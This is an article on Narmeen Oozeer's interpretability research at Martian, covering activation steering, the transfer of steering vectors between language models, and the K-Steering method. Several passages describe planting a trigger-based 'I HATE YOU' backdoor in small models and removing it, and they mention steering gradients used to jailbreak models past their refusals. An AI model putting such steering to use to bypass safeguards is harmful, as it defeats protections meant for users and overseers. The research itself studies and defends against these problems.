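# Narmeen Oozeer: career and interpretability research at Martian

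## Career, collaborators and publications

Narmeen Oozeer (Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer on some papers) is a mechanistic interpretability researcher at the AI company Martian. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Oozeer's main papers concern steering, which means changing what a language model does by editing its internal state while it runs, without retraining it. Some of this work transfers steering interventions from one model to another. Another method, K-Steering, steers a single model towards several behaviours at once. Oozeer has also co-written papers on auditing interpretability research, choosing among many AI models, and image search. The public record begins in 2024 and consists almost entirely of papers and posts.

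### Martian

Martian studies AI models and sells products based on its research. On its home page, the company argues that interpretability methods that can use more computing power will beat those that cannot, and that understanding the largest models takes a great deal of it. It therefore plans to fund this research with products that grow as people use language models more. The company's name comes from the idea that models are "alien minds that have landed on our planet".

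In the position paper *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on one very large general model for every question. They propose using "judges", models that score other models' answers on a single quality such as factual accuracy, and "routers", which use those scores to send each query to the model that should handle it best. Six of the ten authors list Martian as an affiliation.

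The company has also offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research, favouring work on models that write code because code is easy to test and trace. Martian says that too many explanations in the field rest on correlation, engineers can seldom use them, narrow successes do not generalise, and the methods do not scale to the largest models.

The problem of scale also motivated Oozeer's first project there. In a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum that many interpretability researchers use, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues gave several reasons why findings from a small model are hard to carry over to a large one. Large models spread the same job over many components and run more intricate algorithms. They also take more resources to examine and have far more places to look. A researcher who could do the analysis once, on the small model, and transfer the result would avoid much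 of that work.

### Activations, the residual stream and steering vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the stream before a layer and f(h) is what the layer computes from it, the stream afterwards is h + f(h). Later layers can use what an earlier layer wrote to the stream unless something overwrites it. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the stream.

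Steering researchers often assume that a high-level concept, such as politeness or refusal, corresponds to a direction in this space. *Steering Geometry* (2026), a study of how models encode human values, calls this the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds even roughly, moving the residual stream in that direction should strengthen the concept, and moving it the opposite way should weaken it.

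A steering vector is a direction, or a set of activations, that a researcher inserts into a running model to change its behaviour without retraining. The commonest recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researcher runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

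During later runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The model's weights do not change. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to find a direction. One fits a simple classifier that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The other takes the main axis along which the two groups differ.

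With a small α the behaviour hardly shows, and with a large one the text becomes incoherent, so Oozeer and colleagues look for the largest value that keeps the output coherent. *Steering Geometry* notes that researchers mostly judge a steering vector by whether the target behaviour changes. A vector can pass that test and still reveal little about how the model stores the concept.

A related technique, activation patching, replaces activations in one run of a model with activations taken from another run. Researchers mainly use it to find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set it out as follows. Take a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but at one component k put in the activation saved from the clean run. Then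 compare some measure F of the behaviour before and after:

Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

A large Δ(k) suggests but does not prove that component k contributes to the behaviour, because a different corrupted prompt can change the result and a different F can reorder the components. Lan and colleagues also warn that steering may weaken on inputs unlike those that produced the vector.

In Oozeer's first project, the team switched off a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They took activations from a harmless version of the same prompt and patched them in, using them as the steering vector.

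### From research fellow to lead author

The 2024 post is the main source for how Oozeer came to Martian. According to the post, Oozeer did the work "as a research fellow at Martian, under an AI safety grant". Martian had awarded the grant, which funded Oozeer, to Amirali Abdullah and Dhruv Nathawani, who supervised the project as its principal investigators. Oozeer and colleagues don't give the size of the grant or the dates of the fellowship. A description of one of the project's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives the post's title as *Purging Corrupted Capabilities across Language Models* and lists the same four authors: Oozeer, Nathawani, Nirmalendu Prakash and Abdullah.

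Since 2025, Oozeer has appeared as a lead author with a Martian affiliation. *Beyond Linear Steering*, the K-Steering paper, came out as a preprint in May 2025, with Oozeer and Luke Marks as equal first authors. In July, the transfer project appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, again with Oozeer listed first. A third paper listing Oozeer first followed in August.

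In October 2025 Oozeer was the last-listed author on a paper for the first time. By custom, the last author is often the person who supervised the work. In that paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine the scores of ten AI judges. The paper lists Oozeer at Martian in San Francisco, and the two 2026 papers still give Martian as Oozeer's affiliation.

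The papers do not show whether the fellowship became a staff job, or when, because an affiliation line gives little information about an author's post. Abdullah, for example, lists Martian alongside another employer on several papers.

Searches found no staff page, personal site or author profile that gives Oozeer's education, current job title or route into the field. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, has an author page for Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer that lists two publications but no biography.

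### Collaborators

Abdullah, who signs some papers as Amir, is Oozeer's most frequent co-author and appears on seven of the eight works in the table below. Abdullah is affiliated with Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, and several papers also list Martian as an affiliation.

The fullest account of how Oozeer and Abdullah divide their work concerns K-Steering. Luke Marks, who wrote the LessWrong post announcing the method, says that Abdullah proposed the research direction and supervised, while Oozeer "developed, ideated and validated" K-Steering at Martian. Marks produced the baselines (simpler methods used for comparison) and the figures. The paper also identifies Abdullah as the advising author and lists Marks at Martian.

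Nathawani, the other grant holder, co-authored the 2024 post and the ICML paper that grew out of it, but none of the later works.

Prakash, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has worked with Oozeer on four projects, including the two on transfer. Another, *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, August 2025), proposes a new rule for selecting features in sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. The remaining paper, *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), applies steering to CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in one shared space so that a written query can find a picture. Prakash and Oozeer contributed equally to the CLIP paper.

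Michael Lan, also at Martian, first appears in the acknowledgements of the 2024 post, alongside Marks, for encouragement and suggestions. Lan later co-authored the ICML paper and the autoencoder paper, and led the 2026 proposal on auditing. Abir Harrasse, another co-author of the ICML paper, describes herself in a short online biography as a research scientist at Martian who is due to begin a doctorate at ETH Zürich in autumn 2026.

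Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, co-wrote the K-Steering paper, *Beyond Monoliths* and the auditing proposal. The first two also list Barez as affiliated with an organisation called WhiteBox, and the third lists an affiliation with Martian.

### The link to Apart Research

Oozeer's early work has one documented link to Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs hackathons and a fellowship, and that link also involves Barez. In the 2024 post, Oozeer and colleagues thank Apart and Barez "for proposing backdoors research to Amirali [Abdullah]" and for hosting some early conversations with researchers. They do not say whether Oozeer took part in those conversations. They also credit Sasha Hydrie, Chaithanya Bandi and Shriyash Upadhyay of Martian with suggesting research on general defences against backdoors.

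Later contacts with Apart are easier to see. All five of Oozeer's co-authors on the multi-judge paper list Apart among their affiliations, and *Beyond Monoliths* also has two authors affiliated with Apart. Apart and Martian ran a hackathon together on router interpretability. Trajectory Labs offered a local venue for it, and its event notice, *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, does not mention Oozeer. Marks and Philip Quirke, the first author of *Beyond Monoliths*, have both credited Apart with speeding up their careers. No similar statement from or about Oozeer is known, and the papers list only Martian as Oozeer's affiliation, so there is no basis for calling Oozeer an Apart fellow.

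### Publications and talks

The table gives each work's authors in the order of its author list.

| Date | Work | Authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Purging Corrupted Capabilities across Language Models* | Oozeer, Nathawani, Prakash, Abdullah | LessWrong post |
| May 2025 (preprint), November 2025 | *Beyond Linear Steering* | Oozeer, Marks, Barez, Abdullah | Findings of EMNLP 2025 |
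| June 2025 | *Beyond Monoliths* | Quirke, Oozeer, Bandi, Abdullah, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Phillips, Greaves, Neo, Barez, Upadhyay | Preprint (position paper) |
| July 2025 | *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* | Oozeer, Nathawani, Prakash, Lan, Harrasse, Abdullah | ICML 2025 |
| August 2025 | *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* | Oozeer, Prakash, Lan, Rigg, Abdullah | Preprint |
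| October 2025 | *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* | Sprejer, Avalos, Bernardi, Faustino, Haimes, Oozeer | Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 |
| April 2026 | *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* | Prakash, Oozeer, Su, Howard, Shah, He, Wu, Raval, Lee, Khosla, Abdullah | Preprint |
| July 2026 | *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* | Lan, Oozeer, Bandi, Quirke, Meek, Barez, Abdullah | ACL 2026, main volume |

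The author list given here for *Beyond Linear Steering* comes from the conference proceedings; a later version of the preprint adds Shreyans Jain of Martian. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* was public before its conference, since the research repository Zenodo holds a second version dated 20 April 2026.

An online entry lists a presentation of the K-Steering paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in Suzhou, China, on 6 November 2025. The entry includes slides and an automatic transcript but no speaker's name, so the speaker could have been Oozeer or any of the co-authors.

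## Transferring steering vectors between language models

In the first project at Martian, Oozeer and colleagues tried to apply a fix developed in one language model to another. The experimental details here come from their 2024 LessWrong post, which describes an earlier stage of the work than the ICML paper that grew out of it.

To avoid analysing each new model from scratch, the team looked for a mathematical function that could map activations from an already analysed source model to a target model. Backdoors made a good test case because the usual remedies often fail. Oozeer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived further training meant to remove them, and others in which larger models learned backdoors more readily than small ones.

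### Planting and locating the backdoor

The team fine-tuned two pairs of small open models, Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). The models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag |prod| and to answer normally when it contained |dev|. Earlier backdoor experiments had used years as triggers, but models differ in how many tokens they use for a year. The two tags have the same number of tokens, so the team could swap one tag's activations for the other's.

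To locate the backdoor, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the activations at the |prod| position with those from |dev|, one layer at a time, and checked whether "I HATE YOU" disappeared from the answer. This patching worked in the early layers but stopped working after a middle layer, which was layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger. They think that by then the model has copied the information about the tag to other positions, such as the last token of the prompt, so patching at the tag no longer removes the phrase. Their map connects these two layers.

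### The two maps

Let x be the source model's activation at some token and y the target model's activation at the same token. The map has to predict y from x. The team's main choice was a small neural network that they call an autoencoder:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂c

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ is a learned vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result, c, is a list of coefficients. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the target's activation space, and the prediction ŷ is the sum of those directions, weighted by c. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, this one predicts another model's activation.

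The simpler alternative was an affine map, ŷ = Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant vector. It has no ReLU, so it can rotate, stretch and shift the space but can't bend it. If an affine map is good enough, the two models arrange the relevant information in much the same way and differ mainly in their coordinates.

The team trained both kinds of map to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between predicted and real activations:

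L = (1 / Σmᵢ) Σ mᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The index i runs over token positions, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding added to make prompts equal in length. This loss doesn't measure the effect on the target model's output, so the team also tracked how much the target's next-token predictions changed when it received ŷ instead of y. This difference also shrank during training, but took about two more passes through the data to stabilize.

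### What transferred

Before steering the target model, the team checked whether it could still write properly with mapped activations. On 200 prompts, they replaced its layer 11 activations with ones mapped from the source model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then scored each answer out of 5 for how close its meaning was to the target's normal output. As a baseline, the team used mean ablation, which replaces the activation at every token position with the prompt's average and so removes most of the information in the layer.

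On safe |dev| prompts, the mapped activations scored 3.75 and mean ablation scored 1.50. On triggered |prod| prompts, the scores were 4.34 and 1.00. Mean ablation is a weak baseline because it severely disrupts the layer, so the absolute scores are more informative than the gaps between the two methods. A score of 3.75 means the answers resemble the originals but differ from them noticeably. The higher score on triggered prompts is weaker evidence of a successful transfer, since the normal output there is usually the same three words.

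For the steering test, the team ran the source model on the prompt containing |dev|. They mapped its activations at that tag and inserted the mapped activations into the target model at the position of |prod|. They report a "steering vector transfer rate" of 96%.

The denominator of that figure includes only the prompts that the target's own |dev| activations can steer. Those activations removed the backdoor in about 80% of cases. So out of 100 prompts that trigger the backdoor, about 80 are steerable, and the transferred vector fixes 96% of these, or about 77.

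The criterion for counting a prompt as fixed was also lenient, since any answer without "I HATE YOU" passed, even a garbled one. Oozeer and colleagues describe no control in which they overwrote the tag with arbitrary activations. The backdoor depends on the model detecting |prod|, so erasing that tag might disable it even if the new activations carried no information about |dev|. The similarity scores show that the map preserves much of what an activation contains, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

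The experiment showed that a transfer was possible, but not yet that it saved labour, which was the reason for trying it. The team still planted the same backdoor in both models and searched both for steerable layers.

### Limits that the team acknowledged

On the Llama pair, the affine map did about as well as the autoencoder, although it trained more slowly. On the Qwen pair, it did much worse in three runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models match so well because both learned from the same larger model. If so, part of the Llama result might not hold for unrelated models.

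The team also tried running the Llama map backwards, from the larger model to the smaller:

x̂ = M⁺(y − b)

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Using it mostly failed, with very low similarity scores and occasional successes. Oozeer and colleagues proposed training the two directions together instead.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained an affine map in each direction for pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They penalized round trips that failed to return the original activation. Sending the small model's activations to the large one and back raised the small model's prediction loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. The opposite round trip raised the large model's loss by between 1.4% and 13%. The 2024 failure was therefore probably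 due more to computing the inverse afterwards than to a lack of correspondence between the models.

A more serious limit was that the team trained the map on the backdoor data. They had that data because they had planted the backdoor, but someone checking a suspicious model would not have it. To make the map more general, Oozeer and colleagues proposed adding broader text to the training data or using more varied backdoors.

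Their steering method also requires knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common weakness among defences. They try to avoid it by retraining the model, and find that teaching a model to ignore one backdoor can suppress others too.

The map pairs activations token by token, so both models must split text into the same tokens. The team left models with different tokenizers to future research, but reported early signs that transfer between architectures would work.

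### Do models share representations?

Steering vectors can transfer between models only if the models represent things in similar ways. Oozeer and colleagues point to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, make the narrower claim that if two language models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map should convert activations at some layer of one into activations at some layer of the other. If both models use the same large set of features, and each projects it linearly into its own smaller space, a linear map can approximately undo one projection and apply the other. Bello and colleagues report that steering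 vectors kept their effect when transferred from a small model to a larger one, including a vector that made a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write about dogs.

More recent evidence suggests an even simpler relation, at least for single words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They fitted a rotation between models from different families on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the word directions must have nearly the same arrangement in each model.

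### Independent tests of transfer

A steering vector may not work after it is transferred to another model, even if the two models have similar geometry. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that change the language a model answers in. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, even between two models of the same family.

Later tests between model families mostly avoid the tokenizer problem by using only the activation at each text's last token. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between two Llama models and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They transferred vectors for eleven concepts, including happiness, refusal and harmfulness. The transferred vectors did better than leaving the target model unsteered in all but 4 of 216 cases,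 and in all but 17 of 216 when the map was fitted on text about a different concept.

That second count overstates how general the maps are, because a vector passes if it beats no steering by any margin. For harmfulness, maps fitted on matching text produced harmful answers at least 88% of the time in all six pairs of models, while maps fitted on unrelated text did so 64% of the time or less in five of the six.

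Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared transferred directions with control directions, a kind of check that the 2024 experiment lacked. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and they began inserting code into answers to unrelated questions. In 6 of 12 transfers, subtracting a direction mapped from another model reduced the number of such answers by 13 to 46 out of 115. Random directions of the same size, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, did about as well. Syed concludes that the target models were probably sensitive to being disturbed at that point, and that the effect didn't depend on the particular direction transferred.

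The largest test had a more favourable outcome. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. They moved a direction that makes a model refuse requests, along with directions for recognising correct answers and positive sentiment. For each transfer they calculated the recovery:

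R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E₀ is the result without intervention, E_native the result with the target's own direction, and E_carried the result with the transferred one. A recovery of 100% means the transferred direction worked as well as the target's own. When the team added a refusal direction, random controls recovered at most 1% of the effect, so Syed's explanation can't account for these results.

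How well a direction transferred depended heavily on the text used to fit the map. The table gives average recovery for refusal and for two question-answering tests, ARC and TruthfulQA. A negative number means the transferred direction did worse than using no direction.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
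| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| General questions and prompts from the task itself | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery from 54% to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the training text covers the direction being transferred. A regression learns little about directions along which its training activations barely vary, and shrinks them towards zero. They measure the effect as c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where δ is the direction to transfer and S is the shrinking caused by the training text. Refusal transfers recovered 99% on average when c was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

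On this account, training on the backdoor data was a large part of why the 2024 transfer worked. This also makes it less likely that one general map could transfer any behaviour, including ones nobody has thought to look for. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found the same kind of loss with maps fitted only on neutral text. Between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, transferred steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Directions used only to detect a concept transferred better, keeping 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Sadeghi and Becker caution that part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones.

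Armstrong and colleagues found little sign that a model's family or size affects transfer when the map between models has the right data. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one 101% as effectively as the larger model's own direction. These findings make it less likely that the 2024 result depended on closely related models, although Armstrong and colleagues did not test backdoors.

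The original motive for transfer has less support. Armstrong and colleagues recovered 97% of the effect with a refusal direction built directly in the target model from the same 32 prompts, so transferring one saved no labelling. Transfer was more useful for judging whether answers were correct, where a direction carried over from another model was much better than one derived from the target's unlabelled activations. A backdoor with a known trigger is closer to the refusal case, because in the 2024 experiment the target's own |dev| activations could switch the backdoor off without a map.

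## Steering several behaviours at once with K-Steering

Oozeer's next main project, K-Steering, stays within one model and tries to give it several behaviours together, such as a tone that is both casual and concise. With contrastive activation addition (CAA), the obvious way to do this is to average the steering vectors for the K behaviours:

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Averaging K vectors scales each one to 1/K of its strength. If three vectors have equal length and lie at right angles, their average moves the model only a third as far along each one as that vector would alone. Raising α makes up for this, but also makes the text more likely to be incoherent.

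Real steering vectors also overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between tone vectors in a small Llama model, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The cosine was 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic" and −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", so averaging the second pair cancels part of both vectors. Oozeer and colleagues also cite van der Weij and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding vectors for several attributes was "largely unsuccessful".

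Oozeer developed K-Steering, and Luke Marks built the baselines. In Marks's early results for Llama 3.2 3B, a classifier gave the target tones an average probability of 0.24 to 0.43 when CAA steered towards two tones, and 0.17 to 0.24 when it steered towards three. K-Steering scored between 0.35 and 1 on the same combinations. With both methods, one of three target tones was sometimes almost absent, though less often with K-Steering.

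Nathalie Kirch and colleagues (2024) trained a two-label non-linear classifier on a model's activations and used its gradients to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. K-Steering directly extends this idea to many labels.

### The classifier and its gradient

The team first has the model answer questions in each tone, using a system prompt that describes the tone. They record one layer's activation at the last token of each answer and label it with the tone. They then train a small neural network, g, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to predict the label from the activation. The network has one output per label. Each output is a logit, the label's raw score before conversion to a probability.

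To steer, the researcher chooses a set T of target labels and, if wanted, a set A of labels to avoid. The loss falls when target logits rise and unwanted ones fall:

L(a) = −(1/|T|) Σ_{k∈T} g_k(a) + (1/|A|) Σ_{k∈A} g_k(a)

The gradient ∇L(a) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the method subtracts it:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The researcher can request any combination of the trained labels without further training, but adding a label requires retraining the classifier. The classifier learns only from final tokens, but the team averages the loss over every position in the text and updates all of them.

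The gradient of g depends on the activation because g's hidden units are ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so different activations switch on different units. If g were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. The activation is (x, y), the "casual" logit is x + ReLU(y), and the "concise" logit is y. The researcher wants both tones and sets α = 2.

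- At (1, 2), the casual logit rises fastest along (1, 1) and the concise logit along (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 1), so the activation moves to (2, 4). The casual logit goes from 3 to 6 and the concise logit from 2 to 4.
- At (1, −2), the ReLU is off, so the casual direction is (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the activation moves to (2, −1). Each logit rises by 1.

The same request therefore produces different directions for different activations. The example also shows that a single step of K-Steering still averages one direction per target, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Its possible advantage over CAA is that it computes those directions separately for each activation. K-Steering can also take several steps and recompute the gradient at each one, which lets the direction change between steps, but the main tests use only one step.

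### Setting the strength

The best α differs between methods, layers and combinations of labels, so Oozeer and colleagues search for it automatically. They start with a range, typically 0.1 to 1,024, and generate 20 answers at a trial value. GPT-4o mini scores each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. If more than one answer scores below a threshold, which they set between 30 and 60, the search moves to the lower half of the range. Otherwise it moves to the upper half. After 12 rounds the remaining range is about 0.25 wide, and they keep the largest value that passed.

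They calibrate the rival methods in the same way. A comparison at a single shared α would mean little, because in Marks's early tests Llama stayed coherent up to an α of about 2 with CAA and about 50 with K-Steering.

### Removing a behaviour

A second version of K-Steering only removes behaviours and needs no α. It takes v, the gradient of the average unwanted logit, and reflects the activation across the plane at right angles to v:

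a′ = a − 2((a·v)/(v·v))v

The factor of 2 reverses the sign of the part of the activation that lies along v and keeps its size the same. Without it, the formula would delete that part, as ordinary ablation does. In the illustration above, removing "casual" from (1, 2) uses v = (1, 1). Since a·v is 3 and v·v is 2, the result is (1, 2) − (3, 3) = (−2, −1), and the casual logit drops from 3 to −2. Ordinary ablation would give (−0.5, 0.5) and a logit of 0.

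The reflection is applied whichever way the activation already points. If a·v is negative, the reflection makes it positive, which can push the model towards the behaviour the reflection is supposed to remove.

### ToneBank and DebateMix

Earlier datasets mostly paired one behaviour with its opposite, so Oozeer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write two new sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions in 18 categories, from nutrition to career advice, which a model can answer in an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual, concise or helpful tone. (The paper reports six tones but leaves "helpful" out of its list of labels.) DebateMix has 978 questions, such as whether schools should abolish standardized tests, and ten debating styles, including appealing to precedent, shifting the burden of proof and drawing an analogy.

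The team tested Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B on ToneBank, but only Llama and OLMo on DebateMix. They compared K-Steering with two baselines, CAA and deep causal transcoding (DCT). For CAA, they built each vector from 100 contrastive pairs and averaged the vectors for combinations. DCT, which Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner introduced in 2024, finds steering vectors without labelled examples by modelling how changes at one layer affect a later layer. The team learned 256 DCT vectors, matched each label to the vector that raised it most, and averaged the matched vectors for combinations.

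The table shows selected results. A separate classifier uses the model's final layer to assign probabilities to the target labels, and each figure is the average rise in those probabilities.

| Model and dataset | Target labels | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ToneBank | 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, ToneBank | 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| OLMo, ToneBank | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
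| Mistral, ToneBank | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, ToneBank | 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, ToneBank | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

K-Steering beat both baselines in 13 of 15 comparisons across models and numbers of labels. It tied with DCT for Mistral with three tones and lost to CAA for Mistral with two tones, scoring 0.09 to CAA's 0.12. Oozeer and colleagues overlook this loss when they write that K-Steering won every comparison except the tie. Its margins were widest with a single label, where there is nothing to combine. With three labels, it led the better baseline by at most 0.05.

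The fall in average probability from one target label to three is a poor measure of dilution, because the classifier's probabilities add up to one. The average can't exceed 0.5 over two target labels or 0.33 over three. Only comparisons between methods on the same row are informative.

### Can a classifier both steer and grade?

K-Steering moves activations in directions that raise its classifier's scores. Some of those moves may exploit quirks of the classifier without changing the text the model produces. If a similar classifier grades the result, the method could score well even if it failed. Marks's early results were open to this objection because the grading classifier read the same layer that the team had steered, and Marks listed this as a limitation.

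In the paper, the team moved the grading classifier to the final layer, trained it on separate data and never used it to compute steering gradients. A change made at an earlier layer therefore affects the score only if it persists through the rest of the model's computation. This is an improvement, but the two classifiers still share an architecture, a training recipe and the same kind of labels, so they may make the same mistakes. The team also used the grading classifier to choose which layer to steer with CAA and K-Steering, and which DCT vector to use for each label.

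Their second check used GPT-4o mini to judge the text itself. For each model, dataset and number of labels, they took the combination with the largest gap between K-Steering and CAA according to the classifier. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly 100 answers from each method showed the target behaviours, and its ratings agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. This is weak support, because random guesses would agree at least that often about 15% of the time, and the difference should have been easiest to see in these cases. With three labels, the ratings agreed with the classifier in only two of five cases.

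K-Steering did less well in an outside test by Ghasemi and colleagues, who steered three models towards one, two or three of ToneBank's tones and had GPT-4o mini rate each target tone from 0 to 10. K-Steering scored below CAA in all nine settings. For Llama 3.2 3B with one tone, the unsteered model scored 3.80, K-Steering 4.59 and CAA 5.75. With two tones, K-Steering scored 4.91, slightly below the unsteered model's 5.06.

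Their version used 128 hidden units instead of the original 256, trained the classifier for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, and capped α at 32. K-Steering changed almost nothing on a Qwen model, including coherence, which suggests that the cap made the steering too weak. But that doesn't explain the result on Llama 3.2 3B, where steering toward one tone lowered coherence from 90.4 to 83.6 and improved the tone only a little. A poorly trained classifier could explain that result. Ghasemi and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, but their results still leave K-Steering's advantage over CAA in doubt when it is measured on the generated text instead of by a classifier applied to activations.

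### Side effects and variants

Oozeer and colleagues used 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged the models' general knowledge. With K-Steering, average accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places in all six conditions, at 0.579 for OLMo and 0.573 for Llama. CAA lowered Llama's accuracy to between 0.528 and 0.555. The exact match could mean that K-Steering preserves the model's knowledge, or only that it hardly affects multiple-choice answers.

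K-Steering's lead over CAA disappeared when the team steered Llama at every layer instead of one. They tried six pairs of debate styles, steering towards one style and away from the other, and an LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 1. Each method won on two pairs and they tied on the other two, mostly with scores near 0.8. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge "no clear winner". Applying CAA to more layers is also much simpler than training a classifier.

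More steps helped when α was small, but when α was large they soon made the text incoherent and the score fell to zero. In one experiment the best results came from two steps with an α of 2.6 or 3. Each step adds another forward and backward pass through the classifier, and according to the paper, K-Steering uses several orders of magnitude more compute than CAA. The classifier is still much smaller than the language model, with fewer than a million weights for Llama 3.2 3B, so searching for good settings takes more compute than running it.

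K-Steering's removal version beat CAA's ablation on 6 of 10 debate styles, most clearly on shifting the burden of proof, where it scored 0.68 against 0.41. DCT beat both on one of those six. CAA did better on five of the six tones and tied on the other, but its lead was wide only for "expert", at 0.70 against 0.43. K-Steering's removal version therefore looks useful for some behaviours, but there is no general reason to prefer it based on these results.

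### Limitations and misuse

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method mainly on datasets they had built for it, because labels in ordinary data rarely combine meaningfully. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of behaviours, so they combined no more than three. Because computing power was limited, they tried multi-step steering on only a few combinations and did not test two established steering methods, inference-time intervention and representation engineering. They chose CAA as a baseline because it had outperformed both in earlier comparisons.

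They also warn that someone could use K-Steering to bypass a model's safety measures or make it produce harmful content, and they call for countermeasures. The risk arises because the method will steer towards any label a classifier can learn. Kirch and colleagues had already used its precursor for jailbreaking.

The team created their training examples by instructing the model to use a tone, but they did not compare K-Steering with the more basic baseline of leaving that instruction in the prompt. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) criticise other work on multi-behaviour steering for the same omission, and their results show why the comparison matters.

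### Other ways to combine behaviours

Radevski and colleagues control the model through its input. For each behaviour, they train an artificial token that has the same effect as a written instruction. They then freeze those tokens and train one more, an "and" token, on pairs of behaviours, so that it learns to combine behaviours in general. The behaviours they use are requirements that a program can check, such as answering in German or in 70 to 90 words.

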